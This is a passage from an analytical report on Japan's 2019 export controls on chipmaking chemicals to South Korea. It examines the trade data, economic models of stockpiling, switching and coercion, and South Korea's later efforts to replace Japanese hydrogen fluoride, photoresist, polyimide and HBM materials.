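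The second approval for the liquid came on 24 December. Kwon reports in *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?* that Morita Chemical, a Japanese producer, shipped its high-purity liquid on 8 January 2020. For almost four months, and perhaps longer, Japanese firms had no licence to send South Korea the liquid, which probably made up most of the trade by weight. As far as the record shows, no official had refused a sale, but the delay had the same effect as a refusal on a factory waiting for a delivery.

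CISTEC argues that Japan had to be cautious about liquid hydrogen fluoride. Japan shipped about 36,800 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in 2018, and South Korean companies sent roughly 4,000 tonnes on to their own chip factories in China. The South Korean authorities had licensed those shipments, but Japan's licences covered only use in South Korea, so they needed Japanese approval as well. South Korean lawmakers had also found that Japanese import records showed only 120 of the 39,650 kilograms supposedly returned to Japan as defective.

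These are reasonable grounds for checking where the chemical ended up, but they do not explain why the checks had to begin without a transition period for customers who were using it properly.

Exporters could obtain licences by 2020, so the licensing gap cannot explain why the value of Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea was still about 83% lower that year than in 2017, relative to the comparison trade, and 85% lower in early 2021. Kim's explanation is more convincing for this period, because buyers had had time to approve other suppliers and had good reason to want them. South Korea's deputy prime minister complained in August 2019 that imports depended on Japan's "arbitrary discretion", even though Japan was granting permits.

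Buyers also worried about materials that Japan had not restricted. Kim found that South Korea's imports of Japanese phosphoric acid and varnishes for chipmaking jumped in the months after the announcement. Survey evidence in the Korea Economic Institute's *Disrupting Supply Chains* suggests that uncertainty over even a small trade in specialised goods can matter greatly to the firms involved. The collapse seems to have begun with the delay in licensing and lasted because buyers lost trust.

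### Chip production in South Korea

South Korea's chip factories kept running. On 10 October 2019 the country's trade ministry said it had no reports of actual damage to production, and the president's chief policy secretary, Kim Sang-jo, said there was no confirmed case of direct damage to the economy. CISTEC collected these statements to defend Japan's measures, but the officials had no obvious reason to play down the harm, since their government was challenging those measures at the WTO.

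The trade data show a few signs of disruption, but each could have another explanation. In the revised study, Makioka and Zhang found that, relative to other goods, South Korea's chip exports fell in quantity but not in price in the last quarter of 2019. They warn that the memory market was weak at the time and that this estimate could not separate the slump from the effect of the rule.

Imports of chipmaking machines fell much more sharply. In the third quarter of 2019, imports from the Netherlands were 98.6% below the level predicted from the comparison trade, and those from Germany were 97.4% below. Makioka and Zhang suggest that chipmakers put off buying machines because they were short of the chemicals to use in them. This is possible, but a machine from the Netherlands cost almost $17 million on average in 2018, so postponing a few deliveries can remove most of a quarter's imports.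 Chipmakers also tend to cut investment when memory prices are low. The drop was brief, which is consistent with any of these explanations.

Makioka and Zhang also estimate that South Korea's exports of chipmaking machines to China rose about sixfold after July 2019. They read this as a sign that Samsung and SK Hynix were moving some production to their Chinese factories, where Japan's new rule did not apply. But these exports were already about 2.7 times their 2017 level in the first half of 2019, before the dispute, relative to the comparison trade, and China was spending heavily on its own chip industry. The relocation remains a guess without data on what the Chinese factories produced.

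### The losses of Japanese suppliers

Some Japanese companies lost sales because of the rule. If hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 87.9% from the $73 million that South Korea bought in 2018, the loss was roughly $64 million a year. That is tiny relative to Japan's economy, which helps explain why national output did not visibly change, but the loss fell on only a few firms.

Makioka and Zhang collected accounts from four Japanese makers of the restricted materials: Morita Chemical, Kanto Denka Kogyo, Central Glass and Zeon. In the first version of the study, the firms' sales in Japan grew by an average of 16.3% in 2018, then shrank by 0.7% in 2019, 7.9% in 2020 and 4.8% in 2021. Sales at the worst-hit firm, identified only as "firm M", fell by 27.4% in 2020. Firm M is almost certainly Morita, because the first version describes it as a former supplier to a South Korean company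 and the revised version names Morita as that supplier.

The revised version gives a different pattern, with sales down 2.6% in 2019, 2.3% in 2020 and 10.3% in 2021. Both versions show sales falling, but they differ on which year was worst, which is a reason not to rely on any single figure. Company-wide sales are also a crude measure. Zeon is largely a rubber and plastics business, and Central Glass also makes glass for cars and buildings, so the pandemic could have reduced their sales as much as the licensing rule. Makioka and Zhang ran no formal test on the company data and call the evidence only suggestive.

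The same companies did better in South Korea, where their subsidiaries' combined sales were about 56% higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018. The subsidiaries also doubled their capital investment in 2019. The parent companies therefore recovered part of what they lost in Japan through their South Korean factories. Japanese shareholders may have lost little overall, while plants and workers in Japan lost orders that METI's rule had given customers a reason to place elsewhere.

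## When does a dominant supplier have power over its customers?

A supplier has power over a customer if the customer would lose more from a cut-off than from giving in. Economists can estimate the loss from a cut-off only roughly. South Korean buyers abandoned Japanese hydrogen fluoride but stockpiled Japanese photoresist, partly because Japan's licensing rule of July 2019 covered much more of the trade in hydrogen fluoride. The other reason was how well each buyer could manage without Japan.

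### Stockpiling and switching

Kim explains the two reactions with a model of one firm, which makes a product from two versions of the same input, one Japanese and one from another country. Its output is:

q = [θ^(1/ρ) × J^((ρ−1)/ρ) + (1−θ)^(1/ρ) × O^((ρ−1)/ρ)]^(ρ/(ρ−1))

J and O are the amounts of Japanese and other input the firm uses. The weight θ reflects how much the firm relied on Japan before the dispute. The elasticity of substitution, ρ, is higher when buyers switch between sources more readily.

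An order takes two weeks to arrive, so until then the firm can use only what it has in stock. Stocks lose 1.3% every two weeks, which discourages the firm from holding more than it needs.

In July 2019 the firm starts to worry that Japan will later refuse exports, which is a reason to buy more from Japan while it still can. Extra paperwork also makes each purchase from Japan cost more, which is a reason to buy elsewhere. A firm that gets 94% of its photoresist from Japan has few alternatives, so it stockpiles it. A firm that already gets more than half of its hydrogen fluoride elsewhere has less to fear from a refusal, so it orders more from its other suppliers.

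Nobody recorded how likely South Korean buyers thought a refusal was, so Kim estimates it from the number of news articles about the dispute in each two-week period, using a formula whose constants he chose to fit the import data. The estimated probability peaks at 0.445 in the first half of August 2019, when there were 1,617 articles, and drops to 0.036 in periods with none. He estimates the extra cost using data from 2012, when a free trade agreement made it easier for South Korea to import from the United States. He calculates how much cheaper American goods must have become to explain their growing share of each material, then assumes that Japan's rule raised costs by the same percentage. The elasticities come from the economists Christian Broda and David Weinstein, who estimated them from trade data for 1990 to 2001.

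The table shows Kim's inputs and his results, which are averages over 500 simulations. Import values are multiples of the monthly average before the dispute.

| | Photoresist | Fluorinated polyimide | Hydrogen fluoride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's share before the dispute | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Elasticity of substitution | 2.16 | 3.61 | 5.12 |
| Extra cost of importing from Japan | 8% | 12% | 20% |
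| Imports from Japan in July 2019, actual | 1.92 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| Imports from Japan in July 2019, model | 2.02 | 1.29 | 0.20 |
| Japan's share, July 2019 to December 2020, actual | 94.0% | 39.9% | 10.9% |
| Japan's share, July 2019 to December 2020, model | 94.0% | 36.3% | 23.0% |

The model's July results are close to the actual figures for photoresist and hydrogen fluoride and have the right sign for polyimide. The later shares are a weaker test because Kim chose the constants in his news formula partly to match them. Even so, the model gives Japan twice its actual share of hydrogen fluoride imports.

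Kim concludes that the supplier's initial share largely determines whether buyers stockpile or switch. To check this, he gave all three materials the same elasticity (3.63) and the same extra cost (14%). Photoresist imports still doubled in July, and hydrogen fluoride imports still fell, though by 39% instead of 80%. The initial share therefore explains much of why photoresist was different. It explains the other two materials less well, since their shares were almost equal. Kim also used these settings to estimate the effect of Japanese restrictions on twelve other chipmaking chemicals. Imports of sulphur hexafluoride, which had a Japanese share of 33%, fell by only 6%, much less than imports of hydrogen fluoride, which had a share of 43%. He suggests that governments should expect stockpiling when the share is above 70% and switching when it is below 50%. This looks reasonable, but only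 as a rule of thumb.

The switching half of the model is simple enough to check by hand. If Japanese hydrogen fluoride becomes 20% more expensive and the elasticity is 5.12, purchases from Japan relative to other sources fall to 1.2^−5.12, or 39%, of what they were. By this reference's calculation, that alone takes Japan's share from 43% to about 23%, the same as in Kim's full simulation. So in the model the extra cost, rather than fear of refusal, explains nearly all of the lasting loss. But the 20% figure has a weak basis. It comes from a rise in the American share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports from 0.1% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2014, which a couple of new contracts could have caused.

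A more basic objection is that Kim assumes Japan always allowed the exports, so the firm in his simulations fears a refusal but never receives one. In fact, buyers could not import liquid hydrogen fluoride from Japan until November 2019, when, Kwon reports, Japan gave the first approval to the producer Stella Chemifa. The model also leaves out South Korean producers, so it does not include firms that switched to a domestic supplier. Both gaps probably help explain why Japan's actual share fell so much further than the simulated one.

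The twelve unrestricted chemicals offer some support for Kim's mechanism. Buyers stocked up on several of them in 2019 but did not generally move away from Japan, and Japan's share of imports rose for five of the twelve. The model implies roughly this pattern for goods that buyers feared being refused but that required no extra paperwork.

### What it costs to lose a supplier

Kim's three inputs also allow an estimate of how much Japan could have hurt South Korean buyers by stopping sales altogether. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, use a formula for this that is common in trade economics. If a supplier has a share s of a buyer's spending on an input, and the elasticity of substitution is a constant ρ greater than one, losing the supplier multiplies the cost of that input by:

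(1 − s)^(−1/(ρ − 1))

When the elasticity is constant, the buyer's cost raised to the power 1 − ρ is a sum with one term per supplier, and each supplier's fraction of the sum equals its share of spending. Removing a supplier with share s leaves 1 − s of the sum, and solving for the cost gives the formula. It measures the cost of getting the same usefulness from the remaining suppliers if their prices don't change.

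By this reference's own calculation from Kim's values, losing Japan as a supplier would have multiplied the cost of photoresist by about 11, of fluorinated polyimide by 1.26 and of hydrogen fluoride by 1.15. So Japan's rule did the most damage to trade in hydrogen fluoride, where Japan had the least power. Buyers could switch away from Japanese hydrogen fluoride for about 15% more, and they did. Japan had far more power in photoresist, but it restricted only the newest grades.

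A small change in a supplier's share matters more when the share is already large. Going from 94% to 95% adds 17% to the buyer's cost, while going from 65% to 66% adds 2.5%. If Japan had supplied 97% of the photoresist instead of 94%, the multiple would have been about 21. At 65% it would be about 2.5, which is close to the current position because South Korea's reliance on Japanese photoresist was 65.4% in 2024, according to SemiMedia (2025). South Korea still buys most of its imported photoresist from Japan, but by this measure Japan has lost most of its power to threaten.

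Clayton and colleagues emphasise the same effect in finance, where the United States and its allies control more than 80% or 90% of the foreign services that many countries buy. With their elasticity of 1.78 for financial services, a cut-off by a coalition that controls 90% of the supply would multiply the cost of those services by about 19, compared with about 8 for a coalition that controls 80%. China could therefore greatly reduce the American coalition's power by winning a tenth of the market, without gaining much power itself.

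The last few percentage points of supply therefore matter most to a coalition of chip suppliers. In lithography, if the Dutch controlled ASML's sales without Japan, buyers could still get at least older kinds of machine from Canon and Nikon, which hold 6% of the market. A joint control would leave them almost nothing. Japan's decision to join or refuse therefore matters far more than its sales suggest, particularly if its firms would backfill the sales that ASML gives up. A new supplier in China with a few per cent of a market could also weaken a control more than its size would suggest.

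The exact multiples are not very reliable. Kim's elasticities predate the dispute by at least 18 years, and both they and his import data cover broad customs categories. If photoresist had an elasticity of 3.63, the average for the three materials, the multiple at a 94% share would be 2.9 instead of 11. Clayton and colleagues, who use different estimates, also warn that elasticities are notoriously hard to estimate.

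The formula also breaks down for an input with no substitute. The cost goes to infinity as the elasticity falls towards one or the share rises towards 100%, and the formula has no meaning for elasticities below one. Photoresist for EUV machines may well have had no substitute in 2019. Even the multiple of 11 understates the buyers' problem in one respect. Paying 11 times as much for Japanese photoresist would have cost South Korea about $4.5 billion a year at 2018 volumes, which its chip industry could probably have afforded, but chipmakers feared that no amount of money would get them the right photoresist in time.

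The formula leaves out time. Clayton and colleagues intend it for the medium run, when firms have rearranged their purchases but have not yet rebuilt their industries. In the first months a factory can use only the products it has already tested, so a cut-off does it far more harm than the formula implies. After several years the harm is smaller, because new suppliers have appeared. According to the Taipei Times (2019), Tokyo Ohka Kogyo said it takes up to two years to develop a new resist. An analyst at Citigroup told the newspaper that the Japanese firms had built up too much experience for newcomers to match. A government that controls such a material therefore has most of its power in the first two years of a cut-off.

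### Hubs and chokepoints

While the cost formula starts from what one buyer spends, *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) starts from the shape of whole networks. Companies looking for efficiency tend to route their business through a few hubs, and each new user makes a hub more attractive to the next. Banks, for example, send payment instructions to one another through SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that grew from about 500 member firms in 1977 to some 11,000 by 2016. Governments with authority over SWIFT can use it as a weapon, though nobody designed it for that purpose.

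Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use a network hub to gain power over others. It can collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard can watch every cell. Or it can shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either way, the government needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. The United States has access to vast amounts of internet data through American companies, but it lacked the legal means to make them cut off foreign users, so it used them for spying but not for blocking access. The European Union had SWIFT on its territory but could use it only when all its members agreed on sanctions, which they did under American pressure.

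Japan met both conditions in 2019. METI already had a licensing system and took three days to put its new rule into effect. But its authority covered exports from Japan, and may not have extended to Samsung's purchases from JSR's Belgian venture. A government may control only part of what its country's firms sell, even when those firms dominate the market.

When several countries share the hubs, they may have to act together to use them. In the chip industry, the Dutch government can stop sales of EUV machines on its own, but South Korea and the United States would both have to act to cut off high-bandwidth memory completely. Some markets have no chokepoint. Farrell and Newman's example is oil, which has so many sellers that no government controls the trade. The market for ordinary hydrogen fluoride looks more like oil than like SWIFT, which does have a chokepoint and is the closer comparison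 for advanced photoresist.

Farrell and Newman distinguish control of a system that everyone uses from simple dependence between two countries. The 2019 dispute was closer to simple dependence, because Japan withheld its own goods from one customer and did not try to bar South Korea from a shared system. They also tested their theory on finance and the internet, and mention supply chains only briefly. The difference affects how easily a customer can leave. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, so it can hardly leave alone. A chipmaker buys Japanese photoresist because the product is good and its factory is set up for it, so it can change supplier without persuading any rival to follow. A determined company or government could therefore escape a chokepoint in materials sooner than one in finance, provided that someone else can make the material.

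Farrell and Newman attribute the older view to the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who held that dependence usually runs in both directions and that rivals gradually fill the gaps. The hydrogen fluoride case supports this view. Stella Chemifa's operating profit fell by 88% in the third quarter of 2019 from a year earlier, and Kwon reports that some analysts think such losses influenced Japan's decision to approve exports. Farrell and Newman, by contrast, expect concentrated networks to last a long time because they reinforce themselves. Photoresist fits their view better, since Japan kept nearly its whole share through 2020, though that share has since fallen considerably.

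### Why buyers prepare for coercion

A supplier's power gives its customers a reason to depend on it less. Clayton and colleagues study the consequences in a three-stage model. First, every government sets taxes and subsidies for its own firms. Then a dominant country, which they call the hegemon, makes demands of foreign firms and threatens to withhold its inputs from any that refuse. Finally, the firms accept or refuse, and production takes place.

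A firm will accept any demand that leaves it better off than losing the input would. A hegemon that controls the input can therefore demand almost everything the firm gains from using it. In the model, governments act first and anticipate this. If the hegemon will take the whole gain, a country is better off supporting a domestic alternative so that its firms can refuse. In the simplest version of the model, where the input is financial services, every country bans the hegemon's service and subsidises its own. Each country that leaves also makes the shared service less useful to those that remain, which pushes more of them out. The hegemon ends up with no power, and everyone is worse off than if coercion had been impossible.

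Clayton and colleagues call that result stark, and in their general model the retreat is only partial. A hegemon can also earn more by credibly promising to take only a small part of the gain than by demanding everything, because other countries then keep using its inputs. Clayton and colleagues offer this as one reason powerful countries set up international rules that bind themselves.

Japan's white list worked a little like such a promise, although Japan did not create it for that purpose. Buyers in listed countries could expect that their supplies would not depend on case-by-case decisions in Tokyo. If the model is right, South Korea's removal, the first in the list's history, weakened the promise for every other country on it, though there is no direct evidence that buyers in those countries reacted.

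The theory fits the dispute less well in other respects. South Korea did not cut its dependence in advance, presumably because hardly anyone there expected an ally to restrict its supplies. It started to prepare only after Japan had acted, when further restrictions seemed possible. The hegemon in the model also makes a clear demand, so the target knows what it must do to keep its supplies. Japan said publicly that its rule was about security, so it could not say what it wanted in return for lifting it.

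Japan also put pressure on the wrong party. In a separate paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a powerful country can often coerce a firm more easily than a government, because it can exploit the gap between what compliance costs the firm and what that compliance is worth to the country. Governments are useful targets when they can influence firms that the powerful country cannot reach. The direct cost of Japan's rule fell on companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix, which had no say over the forced labour rulings and could do little about the dispute except find other suppliers.

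The theory's most important limit for joint control is that it assumes a single hegemon. When Clayton and colleagues estimate the power of an American-led coalition, they include Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the whole euro area, and assume that all members withhold their goods together. The estimate is therefore an upper bound on the coalition's power, because it requires every member to agree.

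### How use wears out a chokepoint

In 2010, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and Japan was the main target. China supplied nearly all of the world's rare earths at the time. *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* treats the episode as close to a best case for sanctions, but finds that companies adjusted in ways that limited the harm to Japan. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* presents evidence that such restrictions can spur enough innovation among foreign users of the material to leave their industries better off. In 2019, people in the chip industry told the Taipei Times that South Korea would probably respond to Japan's restrictions as Japan had responded to China's.

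By early 2023, Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports had fallen from 32.2% to 7.7%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*. A chokepoint can weaken even if the government that controls it only threatens to use it. Farrell and Newman describe how Western talk of cutting Russia off from SWIFT after the Ukraine crisis of 2014 encouraged Russia to look for other payment systems. President Vladimir Putin said his "American friends" were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Farrell and Newman also report that the American decision to cut the Chinese firm ZTE off from its suppliers appears to have led China to rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

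Not every chokepoint wears out quickly. Buyers found new sources of hydrogen fluoride within a few years because other firms already made something close to it. EUV machines are much harder to copy, so an equally determined buyer can go without a substitute for a long time. A chokepoint can also last because leaving the network means losing its benefits. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network as long as its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and they do not try to predict when that will change.

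They think allies pose the greater danger to American power, because allies already control some of the hubs or could build alternatives that others would trust. European governments accepted American sanctions on foreign firms for years partly because they shared American aims, but they began to look for ways around the US financial system after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. Japan similarly lost part of its hold over South Korea by using it against a country that had seen no reason to protect itself. Other powers now have chokepoints of their own, and in 2025 Farrell warned in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States would have to defend itself against them.

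## How far did South Korea replace its Japanese suppliers?

Within about three years, South Korea had replaced most of the hydrogen fluoride it had bought from Japan, largely with domestic production. It replaced Japanese photoresist much more slowly, and part of the apparent change came from Japanese firms making it in Belgium or South Korea instead. Japanese companies also still supply many of the special materials in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which South Korea needs to keep its place in the AI chip industry.

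### The government's programme

On 5 August 2019, three days after Japan's cabinet approved South Korea's removal from the white list, President Moon Jae-in's government published a plan for materials, parts and equipment, which Koreans shorten to *sobujang*. The government promised a stable supply of 100 items from six sectors, including chips, displays, cars and basic chemicals, with 20 items secured within a year and the other 80 within five years. Either domestic production or a second foreign source could count as a stable supply.

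At the end of December 2019, the National Assembly passed a special law that created a separate budget account and a committee attached to the president's office. From 2020 to 2022 the account had 7.1 trillion won (about $5.4 billion), most of it for developing technology.

Chipmakers have to test a new material on real wafers before using it in production, so the government supported trials on large customers' production lines as well as funding research. The National NanoFab Center, a public institute in Daejeon, built a test line for 12-inch wafers, the size that modern factories use, so that suppliers could try out materials without interrupting a working factory. Samsung and SK Hynix invested in alternative suppliers and shared technology with them, according to a Nikkei report summarised in Jeong's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*.

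Moon's government later extended the list of core technologies from 100 to 150, adding medical materials and future vehicles. His successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, cut the special account by 5.7% for 2023 and moved the committee down to the prime minister's office. The programme has since grown again. Financial News' *Unleashing Bold Innovation to Enhance Competitiveness in Materials, Parts, and Equipment* (2025) describes a second five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, that includes a project to create "super *eul*" companies. *Eul* is the weaker party in a Korean contract, usually the supplier, and a super *eul* is a supplier that its customers cannot do without, as ASML is for chipmakers.

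### Japan's share of imports

| Japan's share of South Korean imports | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 93.2% | 88.3% | 86.5% | 77.4% | 65.4% | Asia Economy, ETNews, SemiMedia |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 41.9% (derived) | 32.2% | 12.8% | 7.7% | no figure | Asia Economy, ETNews |
| Fluorinated polyimide, broad category | 44.7% (derived) | 42.9% | no figure | 33.3% | no figure | Asia Economy |
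| Fluorinated polyimide, narrow category | no figure | no figure | 93.8% | no figure | no figure | ETNews |
| 100 core items | 32.6% | no figure | no figure | 21.9% | no figure | Asia Economy |

Most of these figures are Korea International Trade Association data reported in the press. Asia Economy's *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased* gives the falls since 2018 as 11.4 percentage points for hydrogen fluoride and 34.2 for polyimide, but the two numbers are almost certainly swapped. Adding 34.2 points to the 2022 figure for hydrogen fluoride gives 41.9% for 2018, and adding 11.4 points to the 2022 figure for polyimide gives 44.7%. Both are close to the shares that the economist Kim calculated from customs data for the months before the dispute.

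The newest figure, 65.4% for photoresist, is the least well supported. It comes from SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025), a short trade news item that gives no source for it. The figure does, however, continue the earlier trend.

Import shares can overstate dependence on Japan because they leave out what South Korean factories make at home. They can also understate it because they go by the country a shipment comes from, so photoresist from a Japanese company's plant in Belgium counts as Belgian.

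Broad import figures are a poor guide to changes in chip materials. Japan's share of all South Korean imports fell below 10% in 2019 for the first time since records began in 1965, but Kim Hyewon reports in *The Paradox of Japan's Export Restrictions* that the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry found a larger effect in other industries than in materials and components. Japan's share of South Korea's imported materials, parts and equipment also fell, but the value of those imports from Japan rose from $32.9 billion in 2019 to $39.3 billion in 2021 because South Korea's chip industry was growing.

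### Hydrogen fluoride

Chipmakers need hydrogen fluoride as a very pure liquid and as a gas. Two South Korean companies already in related businesses each took on production of one form.

Soulbrain, with financial backing from Samsung, finished a plant for liquid hydrogen fluoride in early 2020. Mizuho Bank (2023), in *韓国向け輸出管理厳格化措置がもたらした半導体素材産業への影響*, cites reports that Soulbrain's product reached "12N" purity (99.9999999999%). The Japanese producer Stella Chemifa claims 12N "or higher" for its own. SK Materials, now called SK Specialty, began mass production of hydrogen fluoride gas in June 2020 at 5N (99.999%).

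The import figures for 2020 suggest that South Korea replaced most of the lost Japanese hydrogen fluoride with domestic production rather than imports from another country. According to the Korean trade newspaper ETNews, imports from Japan fell from $36.3 million in 2019 to $9.4 million in 2020. South Korea also spent about $2.8 million less on Chinese hydrogen fluoride than the year before. China's share of imports rose from about half to 74.9% only because the total fell from $112.9 million to $73 million. A slump in chipmaking can hardly explain the fall in imports, since spending on Japanese photoresist rose by 22% in the same year. SemiMedia reports that South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from $160 million in 2018 to $60 million in 2024. These figures must cover imports from all countries, because Japan's sales in 2018 were only about $70 million.

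South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride remained far below their 2018 level in 2021 and 2022, despite a temporary rebound. Nikkei counted a 34% rise in 2021 and a further 30% in the first four months of 2022, and concluded that localisation was making little progress. But imports in 2020 were 86% below 2018, so the 2021 rise brought them to less than a fifth of the 2018 figure. Imports for the whole of 2022 were $8.3 million, less than in 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Semiconductor Industry Breathes Easier as Japan Lifts Export Restrictions*.

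SemiMedia reports that Japanese firms still dominate hydrogen fluoride gas, which the most advanced chips need, so South Korea has succeeded mainly in replacing the liquid form, hydrofluoric acid. Some of the acid counted as domestic is also partly Japanese. Mizuho Bank found that Japanese firms' share of the world hydrofluoric acid market held up better between 2019 and 2021 than Japan's exports did, which it attributes partly to their joint ventures with South Korean companies doing the last stage of production in South Korea.

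South Korea also imports fluorspar, the raw material for hydrogen fluoride. It bought 47.5% of its fluorspar from China in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *Korean chipmakers' reliance on Chinese raw materials deepens*. Japanese refiners had relied on Chinese supplies as well, so South Korea has removed the Japanese refiners from its supply chain but still depends on China for much of the raw material.

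### Photoresist

Dongjin Semichem, the main South Korean producer, had developed a photoresist for 193-nanometre DUV machines by 2021. Asia Economy reports that the domestic share of photoresist was zero before 2019 and that Dongjin reached mass production at the end of 2022. Asia Economy is almost certainly referring to EUV grades, because Dongjin had been selling older kinds for decades.

South Korean firms' sales of EUV photoresist must still be small, because three Japanese firms (Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR and Shin-Etsu Chemical) together hold 97% of the market, according to SemiMedia. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) cites a similar estimate of 95%, compared with a little over 70% for all photoresist. EUV photoresist was the only kind Japan restricted in 2019, and it is the kind South Korea has replaced least.

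Most of the fall in Japan's share of photoresist imports, from 93% to 65%, must have come from larger imports from other countries. Domestic production cannot be the main cause. Nearly all the imports were Japanese to begin with, so replacing them with Korean photoresist would have reduced imports from Japan and total imports in almost the same proportion, leaving Japan's share about the same. If nothing else had changed, South Korea would have had to cut its purchases from Japan by 86% to bring the share down to 65%. Those purchases were still growing in 2020, when they reached $328 million.

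JSR's joint venture in Belgium sells EUV photoresist to Samsung. Jeong In-gyo, a trade economist at Inha University, told Asia Economy in 2023 that South Korea had not perfectly replaced any of the three materials with domestic products and had instead rerouted purchases or changed sources.

Other foreign suppliers also invested in making materials in South Korea. The American company DuPont announced in January 2020 that it would develop and make EUV photoresist there. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) began making its own EUV photoresist in South Korea in 2021, according to Mizuho Bank. *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the company finished another plant for chipmaking materials, worth about $73 million, in Pyeongtaek in September 2026.

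A Japanese company's plant in South Korea removes much of the licensing risk for chipmakers there, because its finished products cross no border and the South Korean government has authority over the site. But the company still dominates the market, and Japan keeps some influence because METI's 2019 rule also covered the technology for making the three materials, and a plant abroad may still need ingredients from Japan.

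Samsung and SK Hynix also tried to back a rival abroad. Both had invested in Inpria, an American developer of EUV photoresist, but JSR bought the company in 2021. Jang, in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'*, describes the purchase as moving the main supply of photoresist into Japanese hands, and gives Inpria a market share of more than 90%. That share cannot be right, at least for EUV photoresist in general, because Japanese firms held the whole EUV market in 2019 and 2021 in the data that Mizuho Bank used, and Inpria was American for most of that time. South Korean chipmakers instead lost a possible source outside Japan's control for later generations of chips, through an ordinary takeover that required no action by the Japanese government.

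### Fluorinated polyimide

Two South Korean firms, Kolon Industries and SKC, make polyimide film or have built plants for it. Kolon started mass production soon after the restrictions and was planning exports to China by early 2021. In March 2023 Asia Economy reported that Kolon had greatly narrowed the quality gap with Japan's Sumitomo Chemical, but also that South Korean producers could not yet fully replace the Japanese product. Both can be true, since a film may be good enough for some screens but not others.

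The trade figures are harder to reconcile. In the broad customs category, Japan's share fell from about 43% in 2019 to 33% in 2022. ETNews, using a narrower category, found that Japan's share was 93.8% in 2020 and that the value of imports from Japan had risen 12%. The code ETNews prints, 3902999010, does not fit the international system, in which heading 3902 covers polypropylene and similar plastics and has no subheading 3902.99. It is probably a misprint for 3920999010, since heading 3920 covers plastic film and sheet. If so, Japan still supplied almost all the imported film in 2020, and the fall in the broad category is weak evidence about the product Japan restricted.

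Moon's government claimed that imports of the restricted film had effectively stopped because manufacturers had switched to alternatives such as ultra-thin glass. For foldable phone screens, switching may have been more effective than copying the Japanese film, because it removed the need for the film. Chipmakers can seldom avoid photoresist in this way, because they need it for every printed layer.

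### Dependence on China

As South Korea tried to depend less on Japan, China's share of its imports of materials, parts and equipment grew. South Korea's dependence on Chinese raw materials for chips also rose in 2023 for five of six key materials, according to the Korea Times, which cites the Export-Import Bank of Korea. China's share of silicon imports went from 68.8% to 75.4%, and its share of germanium imports from about 57% to 74.3%. Industry officials quoted by the newspaper expected to keep buying Chinese materials because they were cheap. Price probably did more than the dispute with Japan to increase this dependence, since Japan was never a large source of most raw minerals.

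South Korea had spent seven years preparing for another Japanese restriction, but Chinese export controls caused the next shortage. Kwon Dong-jun (2026), in *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실*, reported on 1 December that the controls had left makers of laser equipment for chip factories short of parts containing germanium, disrupting their production.

American policy pushes South Korean chipmakers away from Chinese suppliers. Kwon Dong-jun's *中 거리두는 韓반도체, 소부장 공급망 재편* (2026) describes plans at Samsung and SK Hynix to buy less equipment from Mattson Technology, a Chinese-owned firm, and more from South Korea and the United States, in case American rules on China become stricter. The safest foreign supplier for a South Korean chipmaker therefore depends on which government it expects to impose restrictions next.

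### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is newer than the chips at issue in 2019, and its production has added new Japanese suppliers. The manufacturer has to fill the tiny gaps between the stacked chips with a material that holds the stack together, protects the joints and carries heat away. Taller stacks have narrower gaps, which makes a suitable material harder to develop.

TrendForce's *Memory Giant, Fragile Link* (2025), which relays a ZDNet report, lists the Japanese firms that supply SK Hynix's HBM production. Namics supplies nearly all the filling, known as underfill. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo provides most of the photoresist, and SK Hynix buys a large share of its silicon wafers from Shin-Etsu. JSR and Asahi Kasei supply the compounds that encase the chips. DISCO has more than 90% of the world market for machines that grind and cut wafers. South Korean firms have done better in equipment for some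 other steps. Hanmi Semiconductor, for example, makes machines for bonding chips together.

Work on substitutes is under way but late. *LG화학, HBM 접합소재 독립 이끈다* (Kwon Dong-jun, 2026) reported in November 2026 that LG Chem had begun developing the type of liquid compound that SK Hynix uses to fill the gaps in a stack after soldering it. LG Chem had already made the type of film that Samsung and Micron place between chips before pressing them together under heat. Customers were still evaluating the film, reportedly with good results, so South Korea's best-known attempt to replace the Japanese bonding materials had not yet passed its customers' tests in late 2026, even though the country led the world in HBM.

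Other products that go into AI hardware also come from Japan. Asia Economy reported in 2023 that Japanese companies made all of the world's ABF, an insulating film used in the boards that hold processors. SemiMedia reports that foreign firms supply over 90% of South Korea's polishing slurry and of its EUV mask blanks, the plates that are made into patterned masks for EUV printing.

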